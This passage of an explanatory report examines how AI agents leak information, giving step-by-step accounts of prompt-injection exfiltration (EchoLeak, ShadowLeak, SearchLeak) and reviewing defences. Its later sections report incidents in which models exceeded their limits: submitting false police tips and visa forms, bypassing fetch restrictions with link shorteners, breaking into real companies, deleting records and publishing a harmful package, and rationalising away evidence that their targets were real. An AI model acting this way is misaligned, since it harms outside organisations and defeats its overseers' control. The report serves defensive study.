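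Opus may have guessed better or judged more generously, and the test can't separate the two. But if even half of that difference reflects better guessing, PA-DR mostly protects facts in documents and does much less to hide what a company is investigating, which would leave Corvane exposed.

### What the network reveals without the queries

An observer on the network, such as an internet provider, usually sees only which sites a computer contacts, when, and how much data passes. Encrypting a connection doesn't hide the site's name, because the computer often looks up the site's address without encryption and normally sends the name unencrypted when it opens the connection.

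Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested how much such an observer can work out. They studied agents that run on the user's own computer, which people often choose for privacy. A research agent of this kind contacts 70 to 140 different domains for one question, in a short burst. (A domain is the main part of a web address, such as wikipedia.org.) The attack has three steps:

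1. The observer runs a similar agent on prompts of its own and records the domains it visits.
2. It filters out advertising and tracking services, and very small transfers, because these reveal little about the task.
3. It gives a language model five of its recorded pairs of domains and prompts, followed by the victim's list of domains, and asks for the prompt behind that list.

Jeong and colleagues report that the attack recovers over 73 percent of the "functional and domain knowledge" in a prompt. This figure is an average similarity score, not the share of prompts recovered. GPT-4 rated how closely each guess matched the original prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. On 20 test prompts, the guesses scored 0.77 for having the same purpose, 0.74 for needing the same kind of source and 0.52 for naming the same things. The scale is generous, since guesses still scored 0.35 for purpose when the observer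 could see only 2 percent of the domains.

The attack therefore recovers the gist of a request. Jeong and colleagues would count "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" as a successful reconstruction of a request to compare Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads, because an agent would visit much the same sites for both. Sometimes an observer needs only the gist. If Corvane ran its agent on its own network, its internet provider would see visits to Tarnfield's domain and a competition authority's close together, and could guess what the request was about without a language model.

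Adding the exact timing of visits did not consistently improve the guesses. Adding full page addresses, which the websites have but the network normally doesn't, made them clearly better.

The same records also reveal things about the user, especially over time. Jeong and colleagues used profiles of invented people, each with 32 traits such as age, religion and occupation. For each person, they wrote a week of prompts that drew on five of the traits, openly or by implication, and had a language model infer all 32 from the domains visited. After three sessions, most profiles had 6 to 10 traits with a similarity score above 0.7. After seven sessions, most had 12 to 14, and the most exposed had 19.

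The attack scored 0.98 on health insurance, 0.90 on veteran status and 0.88 on employment status. It scored between 0.73 and 0.77 on religion, race and sex. Some of these figures probably overstate how well the attack works. If the profiles resemble the American population, an observer who guessed "insured" and "not a veteran" for everyone would also score well. The increase in scores from three sessions to seven is better evidence, because a fixed guess wouldn't improve with more records.

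Moving the agent to a provider's servers hides the list of sites from the user's network, but that network can still see the encrypted traffic between the user and the provider. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that an eavesdropper can recognise which agent someone is using from the pattern of this traffic, and can infer personal attributes from the mix of agents that person uses over time. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) lists other attacks on AI services, including one that infers the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of packets. In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), researchers generated traffic with agents that browsed in the style of different personas, and found that encrypted traffic could reveal both the style and the site.

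### Clicks as disclosures: SPILLage

A website's operator can observe more than someone watching the network, because the site also receives what the agent types and clicks. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each task came with background about an invented shopper, only some of it relevant. For example, someone buying glucose test strips has to reveal an interest in diabetes supplies, but not a divorce.

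An agent could reveal a user's divorce by typing "glucose test strips for recently divorced women", or by typing only "glucose test strips" and then clicking a filter for divorce party supplies. A check on typed text would catch only the first. An agent could also reveal a user's taste for expensive brands less directly, by repeatedly picking the "premium" filter without naming a brand.

Roh and colleagues ran each task with two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, and three OpenAI models that have since been superseded. They conclude that agents disclose irrelevant facts about five times as often through behaviour as through text, but their tables show that the balance varies by site and type of disclosure. With Browser-Use and GPT-4o on Amazon, they counted 905 direct disclosures through clicks and similar actions, and 182 through typed text. The same combination on eBay produced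 28 disclosures through actions and 58 through text. On both sites, it made most of its indirect disclosures by typing.

Some of the counts also depend on a debatable idea of relevance. In one prompt the shopper writes, "I really want test strips with Bluetooth connectivity", which the researchers class as irrelevant. They therefore count an agent that clicks on a Bluetooth product as oversharing, though many shoppers would say it had followed instructions.

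A privacy instruction did worse here than in the MosaicLeaks tests. Roh and colleagues told one agent to be careful not to use irrelevant information, and its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9 to 86.0 percent. They suspect the warning drew the model's attention to that information. The test used only 13 invented shoppers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked much better. The agent can't disclose details it never received, and Browser-Use's success rate also rose from 73.4 to 99.4 percent. Part of that gain may come from the way the prompts were written. The same shopper asks for cheap strips in bulk and claims to love premium brands and sleek packaging, so deleting the claim removes a contradiction. The researchers also knew in advance which details were irrelevant, whereas a real filter would have to work that out.

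They also tested three commercial products by hand, using ten prompts. Brave AI Browsing and ChatGPT Atlas typed short queries such as "glucose test strips bulk" and disclosed nothing irrelevant to the task. Perplexity's browser, Comet, sent Amazon information about the shopper's divorce, anxiety, medication, income and wellness budget. On another task, it pasted an entire forwarded email about childhood abuse into the search box of Psychology Today's website.

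### What the signals are worth to others

The Comet test is a documented case of an agent giving a seller commercially useful information. When a shopper asked for the cheapest test strips, the agent disclosed the shopper's income, monthly budget and favourite brands. A seller could use these details to estimate how much the shopper would pay. Roh and colleagues chose shopping sites partly because they log customers' behaviour in detail for personalisation and advertising. The researchers did not test whether Amazon changed a price or a recommendation as a result.

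The uses these studies suggest for competitors and investors are hypothetical. Jeong and colleagues describe how a rival might buy browsing records from an internet provider or a data broker and learn of a planned acquisition or funding round, but they present this as a possible use of their attack and cite no instance of it. The private facts in MosaicLeaks concern fictional companies and include how many job applications a company received and how far it had moved its systems to the cloud. An investor might well pay for such facts about a real company, but Gurung and colleagues deliberately treated them all as equally sensitive and did not estimate what any of them was worth. The studies measure what an observer can infer, and none documents anyone trading on the information or using it to set a price.

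### Decoys, fewer sites and indiscriminate fetching

A user who can't hide requests from an observer can try to make those requests misleading. Jeong and colleagues had a model write decoy questions for each real one, and the agent researched them all at the same time. A question about recognising depression in a friend might go out alongside one comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep. The user receives only the answer to the real question.

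One decoy lowered the observer's score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.57. Oddly, shuffling all the domains together, instead of keeping each question's domains in order, weakened the defence and raised the five-decoy score to 0.65. Decoys did less to hide personal traits. The median score for occupational traits fell by about a quarter, but scores for habits and behaviour did not change.

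Using five decoys takes six research runs to produce one answer, and every decoy leaves its own records with search engines and websites. The protection also may not last. According to *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (2024), earlier systems that relied on fake queries failed against more capable observers, who could tell the fake queries from real ones. Decoys hide the real question only among a few others. If Corvane's agent searched for the merger thresholds of five other companies as well, an observer would still have a list of six that included Tarnfield.

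Visiting fewer sites also makes purpose harder to infer, and it saves the user time, while decoys take extra time. Jeong and colleagues found that an agent could skip 90 percent of the domains it visited with almost no change in the quality of its reports, which a model scored at 8.54 out of 10 instead of 8.55. The observer's score for inferring purpose fell to 0.61, the same as with one decoy. Quality dropped noticeably only when the agent kept 2 percent of the domains.

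A hostile website can arrange its links so that whichever one the agent follows reveals something about its task. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that four existing defences did almost nothing to prevent this, because the agent never sends anything confidential. They propose that when an agent opens a page, its software should fetch everything the page links to, whatever the task. The agent then chooses among the stored copies, so nobody outside can see its choice. If it needs something that isn't stored, the software requests it together with randomly chosen pages, in random order.

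Liang and colleagues measured the attacker's success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true topics the attacker found with the share of its guesses that were correct. The defence lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker still found 91 percent of the true topics, but only 29 percent of its guesses were correct, down from 87 percent. The defence therefore adds false topics without hiding the real ones, and an attacker with other information about the user could discard some of the false ones.

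The agent fetched 27.9 pages per question instead of 6.5 and took about 1.3 times as long. Website owners have to handle the extra traffic. Fetching every link is also risky if the agent is logged in to a site, because some links delete things when opened. An operator would have to use the method only when the agent is logged out.

### Local copies and private retrieval

The surest way to hide a search is to run it on one's own computer. Corvane could keep a copy of the merger rules of the countries where it does business and a commercial database of company accounts. Its agent could then answer the question about Tarnfield without contacting anyone, and outsiders would see only a large download at regular intervals. Corvane would have to pay for the database and keep everything current, because an outdated threshold could produce a wrong answer. It would also have to download the rules and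 the full database in advance, because fetching only Tarnfield's accounts on the day the question came up would reveal its interest in that company.

*Private information retrieval* offers similar secrecy without a complete local copy. These cryptographic methods let someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing to the server which one it was. Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues built a search engine on a related idea in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*. The user's computer converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and encrypts the list. The server compares the encrypted list with its web pages without decrypting it, and returns encrypted scores that only the user's computer can read.

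Tiptoe, a search engine that hides queries from its own servers, needs a lot of computing because it has to process the whole collection for every query. Skipping any pages would reveal that the user wasn't interested in them. Tiptoe searches about 360 million pages on 45 servers. *PIR 3*, a set of lecture slides from a Stanford course, reports that one search takes 2.7 seconds, uses 145 core-seconds of computing (a core-second is one processor core working for one second) and transfers 57 MiB of data. An agent that made a dozen searches would use about half an hour of processor time and transfer nearly 700 MiB. According to the slides, Tiptoe's results also can't compete with those of ordinary search. It handles general phrases such as "knee pain" better than exact strings, so it is less suited to looking up a company by name.

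Newer systems are much faster on smaller collections. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu et al., 2026) combines matching by exact words with matching by meaning. The server prepares an index that lists the documents in which each word occurs most often. The user's computer privately retrieves the entries for the words in the query, then the numerical representations of the documents those entries list, and does the final ranking itself. The number and size of the messages don't depend on the query, so observers can't infer anything about it from the pattern of traffic either. One version took as little as 0.098 seconds per query, compared with 0.293 for the fastest setting of the best earlier system. Another version was slower but led to more relevant answers than the earlier system.

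Nguyen and colleagues tested this on two fixed public collections. In the type of private retrieval they use, the server first sends the collection to the user's computer, which prepares secret data for later queries. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia or a set of laws, but would be very demanding for anything as large and changeable as the web.

According to *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), the privacy proofs of existing systems that encrypt queries all assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the distrust that leads people to encrypt queries. A dishonest server could return altered results, and an agent would base its answer on them.

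A company can't adopt private search on its own, because the search provider has to run the servers that support it. Agents that rely on Google or Bing still send their queries in readable form. Private search also hides only the queries. If Corvane's agent used it to find Tarnfield's annual report and then opened the report on Tarnfield's website, the visit would still appear in Tarnfield's access log.

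## Private data sent out inside a web address: the EchoLeak flaw

Tarnfield's access log records the full address of every page requested. An address can include text after a question mark for the server to interpret, such as a product number on a shop's site. An attacker can use the same space to receive stolen information. If an agent requests `picture.png?note=tarnfield` from an attacker's server, the word "tarnfield" appears in the attacker's log.

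The attacker's server has the address as soon as the request arrives, even if it returns only a blank page or a broken image. The user may not notice the request, because software often loads images and link previews in the background, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Anthropic warns developers that website publishers may retain whatever was in an address that its model, Claude, fetched.

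### Why an agent would send such a request

The usual cause of such leaks is prompt injection. A model receives the user's question, the operator's instructions and the contents of any email or web page as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An office assistant that reads email and can load web addresses has all three.

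*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the attack works on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers placed a secret in the model's context. In each run, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. The server received a request in 423 of 480 runs. In 95 percent of those cases, the user got a harmless-looking summary, so a safety check on the answer would have found nothing wrong. With 120 ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

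The setup favoured the attacker, since the secret was in plain view and the model had almost no safety instructions. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because the model refuses, though one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

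Telling a model to keep a secret seems to help little. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), researchers removed the rule that told agents to protect confidential data. Crude attacks still failed every time, and the success rate of attacks worded as part of the task rose only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent, a difference that could be chance. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, though its underlying model leaked up to 100 percent of the time under the same conditions when reached directly through OpenAI's developer interface. Something in the product presumably stopped the leak, but the researchers couldn't see inside it to find out what.

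### EchoLeak step by step

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Had Corvane been the target, the attack would have gone roughly like this:

1. An outsider emails a Corvane employee. The text includes instructions that Copilot will follow if it reads them.
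2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot gathers relevant material from the employee's mail and files, and the outsider's email is among it.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model writes an answer that includes an image. The image's address contains a sensitive detail from the other material, such as the price Corvane would pay for Tarnfield.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and requests the image.
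5. The attacker reads the price in a server log.

The outsider needed only the employee's email address. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Aim Labs' own account, Ravia (2025) says that Copilot did not restrict who the sender could be and that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Security researchers call it *zero-click* because step 4 happens automatically. With an ordinary link, the employee would have had to click. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot retrieved Aim Labs' test email for questions on various topics, so an attacker would not have had to guess the exact question.

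Anything in Copilot's context was at risk. According to Ravia, this covered the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. It did not include files the employee had no right to open. A web address is too short to hold a folder of documents, but it can easily hold a password or a purchase price.

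The model wrote a web address, and the browser fetched it as the answer appeared on the screen, so the model itself made no tool call to the attacker's server. A check on the finished answer could therefore have stopped EchoLeak, but it would have come too late for Corvane's search. Microsoft had such a check, which removed outside links, along with a filter for injected instructions and a browser rule limiting where images could come from, but Aim Labs got past all three.

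In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, the request left earlier. The attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that works through many sources before it reports, while it was connected to the user's Gmail account. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring software would necessarily have recorded it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

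### The fix, and whether anyone used the flaw

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak in May 2025, about four months after the report. The fix was on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, say that Copilot now strips embedded images and some links from outside content before the model reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside emails from Copilot in certain situations. Using them makes Copilot less useful, because much of what people want summarised comes from outside their company.

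Microsoft said it had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers, and Aim Labs knew of no such case. Microsoft runs the service, so it was better placed than its customers to look for attacks. An affected employee would have seen at most a broken image and would have had little to report.

People disagree about how serious and how new EchoLeak was. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Ravia calls it the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to do concrete damage to security, and Aim sells protection against such attacks. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported a zero-click leak through images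 to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft closed it in Bing Chat that May by generally blocking images. Ravia also makes a narrower claim, which holds up better, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only certain kinds of data.

### Allowing only approved websites

Since nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, several defences restrict the addresses it can reach. The simplest is a list of approved domains. Lan and colleagues compared it with defences that work only if the model complies, and ran each one 30 times.

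| Defence | Runs in which the secret's destination received a request |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| An instruction to treat web content as data, not commands | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 0% |

With the list in place, the agent still tried to send the secret in every run, and the software blocked every attempt. The comparison slightly overstates how well the list works, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include.

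OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on lists of approved websites. Many reputable websites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at an approved site and finish at an attacker's. A short list also rules out most of the web, and if the software asks the user about every other site, people get used to the warnings and click through them. An approved list suits an agent that needs only a few sources. For example, Corvane could let its merger agent open only competition authorities' websites, but it would then have to find Tarnfield's accounts some other way.

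### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT applies to the exact address rather than the site. Software lets ChatGPT load an address on its own only if OpenAI's crawler has already seen it. The crawler is a program that finds public pages as a search engine would, and it has no access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler hasn't seen the address, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

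An address that an agent has just written to include Corvane's purchase price will almost certainly not be in the index, so this rule would have kept an image like EchoLeak's from loading automatically. The rule works even if the model has been completely fooled.

Under the rule, an attacker whose pages are in the index can still learn a little from which links the agent chooses, as in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Rehberger described this possibility in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper. He suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would limit how much an attacker could learn this way. He says ChatGPT also accepts any address that the user has typed. The rule doesn't check what a page contains, so an agent may still read false or malicious instructions on a page that has been public for years.

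The rule makes an agent less useful for pages that a crawler is unlikely to have seen, such as an article published minutes ago, a document shared by private link, or a page of results from a website's own search box. For these pages, the user has to approve the request or do without the source. Whoever applies the rule also needs an index of the web, which a company such as Corvane could hardly build for its own agent.

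In March, OpenAI described a broader version, called Safe Url, which tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. The mechanism also covers searches in Deep Research, so it applies to disclosures like the one in Corvane's search as well as to web addresses. Lan and colleagues doubt that users can judge such requests, because an attacker can present one as a routine technical check, though seeing the actual data should make the decision easier.

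Rehberger still worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the protection or use it. He had earlier found that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked a previous version of it.

### Fetching only addresses already in the conversation

With Anthropic's web fetch tool, which developers can add to agents built on Claude, Claude may fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, so the tool needs no index. *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to the tool, lists the permitted sources as the user's messages, the results of the operator's own tools, and the results of earlier web searches and fetches. An address that appears only in Claude's own writing does not count. The tool also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or access key, unless the key was in the operator's instructions or the text of a user's message.

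The reasoning is that an attacker who writes an address in advance cannot include a secret they don't yet know. Only the model could add the secret, and the tool rejects addresses the model has altered. Ordinary code makes this check, so persuasive wording in an email has no effect on it.

The agent's choice of links can also give information away under this rule. Willison (2026) reports a July case in which Ayush Paul exploited this in the Claude chat app, which remembers facts about its users. Claude could follow links in pages it had already fetched, and Paul used a series of such links to obtain the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

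That change apparently doesn't apply to developers by default. Anthropic's guide still lists addresses from earlier fetches as permitted, so an operator who wants the stricter behaviour has to switch that source off. An address that Claude composed can also count as already present if a tool repeats it, for example by running Claude's code and returning the output. The guide shows how to exclude such a tool.

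The restriction makes Claude less useful for research. It can't guess the address of next year's annual report from this year's, or fill in a website's search terms by editing the address. If an operator's standing instructions mention a page, Claude can't open it until the same address appears in a permitted source. Removing links in fetched pages limits research more, because people normally move around a website by following links.

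The rule also applies only to the fetch tool. It doesn't limit the words Claude sends to a search engine or control which images an operator's chat window loads, so a developer could use Anthropic's tool and still build an application with EchoLeak's weakness. In an English edition of the guide, Anthropic acknowledges a "residual risk" and advises using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

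### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026, researchers at Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, another way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, through its Enterprise Search feature. The Next Web reports that it combined three bugs and could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Unlike EchoLeak, it worked only if the victim clicked a link.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a severity score of only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft has since mitigated the flaw. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so link filters were unlikely to flag it, and an employee who checked the address would have had little reason to hesitate.

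## Real forms and systems reached during tests: Anthropic's 2026 incident reports

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both needed an attacker. In 2026 Anthropic reported a series of cases in which its agents, which nobody had tried to trick, sent forms and commands to real organisations. Much of this happened during tests, when no user was waiting for an answer that a safety check could have withheld.

### Four kinds of unintended action

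The broadest account is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which came out on 9 October. It covers evaluations, which are tests of a model, and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic sorts Claude's actions into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
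- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool

In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and looked for a way around it instead of stopping. Some workarounds, such as the link shorteners, can bring in another third party. A shortening service stores the original web address so that the short link can forward visitors to it, and it often counts the visits. An agent that uses one to get past a restriction therefore leaves a record with a company that had no part in the task.

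Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. The public knows more about two of the cases because the recipients spoke about them.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

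On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was practising on web forms when it submitted a tip on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved homicides. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the model posed as someone with knowledge of a case. The tip was marked as spam.

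Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Police officials then met with company representatives. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic probably spent most of those 81 days unaware of the tip. *Exclusive: Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes a statement from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, who said that Anthropic had discovered in late September the incidents it was disclosing. If the tip was one of them, Anthropic didn't notice it for about ten weeks, then took another week or two to tell the police.

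A revealing search gives its recipient information about the sender, whereas the false tip gave the police false information about a killing. The police can ignore or delete the tip, but Anthropic can't take it back. Only Anthropic could have corrected it, and Anthropic did not know there was anything to correct, so if an officer had believed the tip, detectives might have spent the summer on a false lead.

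Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model found real evidence and decided to report it, as agents did in some of the cases described in the next section.

### Twenty visa applications

The State Department received more submissions than the police did. A department official told Curi and colleagues that one of Anthropic's testing models had submitted one application for a non-immigrant (temporary) visa in May and another 19 in August. The model used the public form on the department's website. The official said the department had processed none of the applications and nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the matter to the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application.

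Anthropic's report neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 20. Its category of sensitive forms and its statement that federal websites were involved are both consistent with the visa applications. But Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, and Curi and colleagues note that it gave no details about agencies other than the Philadelphia police. The number therefore rests on the State Department's account, though the department was well placed to count the applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, also attributes the visa account to a department spokesman.

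*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the model submitted them after its practice environments failed to load. The official's remarks to Curi and colleagues include neither detail, and Auton AI News, which published the article, is not an established news organisation. The explanation is still plausible, because an agent told to complete a form but given no working practice copy could easily find the original on the web.

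The gap between May and August matters more than the number of applications. If Anthropic discovered the first application only in late September, it had no reason to change the test before the model submitted the other 19. The State Department gave no sign of having noticed either. An incomplete application on a public form probably looks as if a person gave up halfway, so the recipient is unlikely to report it.

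### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the incidents it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. It found them after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own tests two days later.

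The tests were all *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connected, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

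Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside investigation, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

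Together the incidents involved seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it concluded about its target | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth | The model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | Four runs attacked the same company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
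| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was a simulation | Fifteen systems ran a harmful software package that the model had published, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, until late in the run | The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before stopping |

Mythos 5's package harmed a security company that the model did not know existed. The model had published the package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. The company's scanner, which automatically downloads new packages to check them for malware, downloaded this one too. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then the model had the company's credentials. Unlike a search or a form, which goes to a recipient the agent chose, a package on an open registry can reach anyone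 who downloads it.

The deleted records are the clearest example of a side effect that nobody outside the company could reverse. The company itself could recover them only if it had a backup. Anthropic's July report described the data that Opus 4.7 had taken, but only the September account mentioned the deletion.

By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations it then knew about. Neither had detected the activity. A company may also miss an ordinary break-in, but the attacker is unlikely to notify it. These companies learned of the damage only because Anthropic read its own transcripts.

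The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem, though it had left internet access on deliberately, as was its standard practice at the time. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

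That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The rates are not directly comparable, because the institute counted any unsanctioned action while Anthropic looked for serious incidents, and most of Anthropic's test environments presumably had no working connection. But the difference suggests that Anthropic's low rate owes more to sealed environments than to restraint by the models.

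### What happened when Anthropic reran the tests

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). The models had been misinformed about the internet, and in their written reasoning they often called the outside world a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

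Six weeks later, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

Much of the evidence came from restarting the models partway through the recorded runs, sometimes after changing what they could see. The three models responded differently:

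- Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm when the evidence of a real internet was clearer, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.
- The internal research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

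Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the incident to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the earlier part of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the results contained enough evidence to do so, at least for a model that had not already spent hours on the task.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the test environment for giving the model false information, which it believed, and stresses that the same partner built all four tests. The environment explains how the calls got out, since none would have reached anyone if the connection had been closed. But the reruns make it hard to conclude that Mythos 5 simply believed what it was told.

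To test newer models, Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30 percent rate could therefore overstate how often they would take them on the real internet. It could also be about right if they would convince themselves that the real internet was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

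### Why the model's belief does not protect the recipient

Unless someone adds a label, the recipient cannot tell from a tool call alone that it is part of a test. The visa form accepts the same fields from an applicant and from a model practising on forms, and a company's database deletes the same records whether or not the model thinks the company is fictional.

A model's belief about its environment can affect whether it makes a call, but once software has sent the call, the effect depends on what receives it. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation can break into a real company, whereas a sealed simulation protects outsiders whatever the model believes. During the incident, Mythos 5 responded several times to signs of a real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. This was correct, and it was a reason to stop, because the step could affect a real system.

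Designers try to make practice targets realistic, which makes this mistake easier. The fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real site and assumed it was the intended one. The internal research model also started looking elsewhere after failing to reach its assigned target. If Cross is right about the practice environments, the visa applications followed the same pattern. The risk is therefore predictable when a model can't reach its practice target, and a test could end at that point.

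An ordinary company could make the same mistake without running a hacking exercise. If Corvane tested its agent on a copy of the competition authority's enquiry form and the copy failed to load, the agent might submit the real form. Corvane could explain that it was only a test, but the official would still know about Tarnfield.

Telling a model that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor form of containment, and it may make matters worse by giving the model a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7's reruns support this, because the model responded to evidence about permission. A rule about permission is also easier for the model to follow, because if it knows that a company is out of scope, it does not need to work out whether the company is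 real.

Automated monitors can repeat the mistakes of the model they check. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run to detect reckless behaviour. They flagged the other incidents in the test but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they relied on its reasoning and classified the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. A record of the addresses contacted would be stronger evidence of whether the model had reached real systems.

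### Minimal impact and the recipients' complaints

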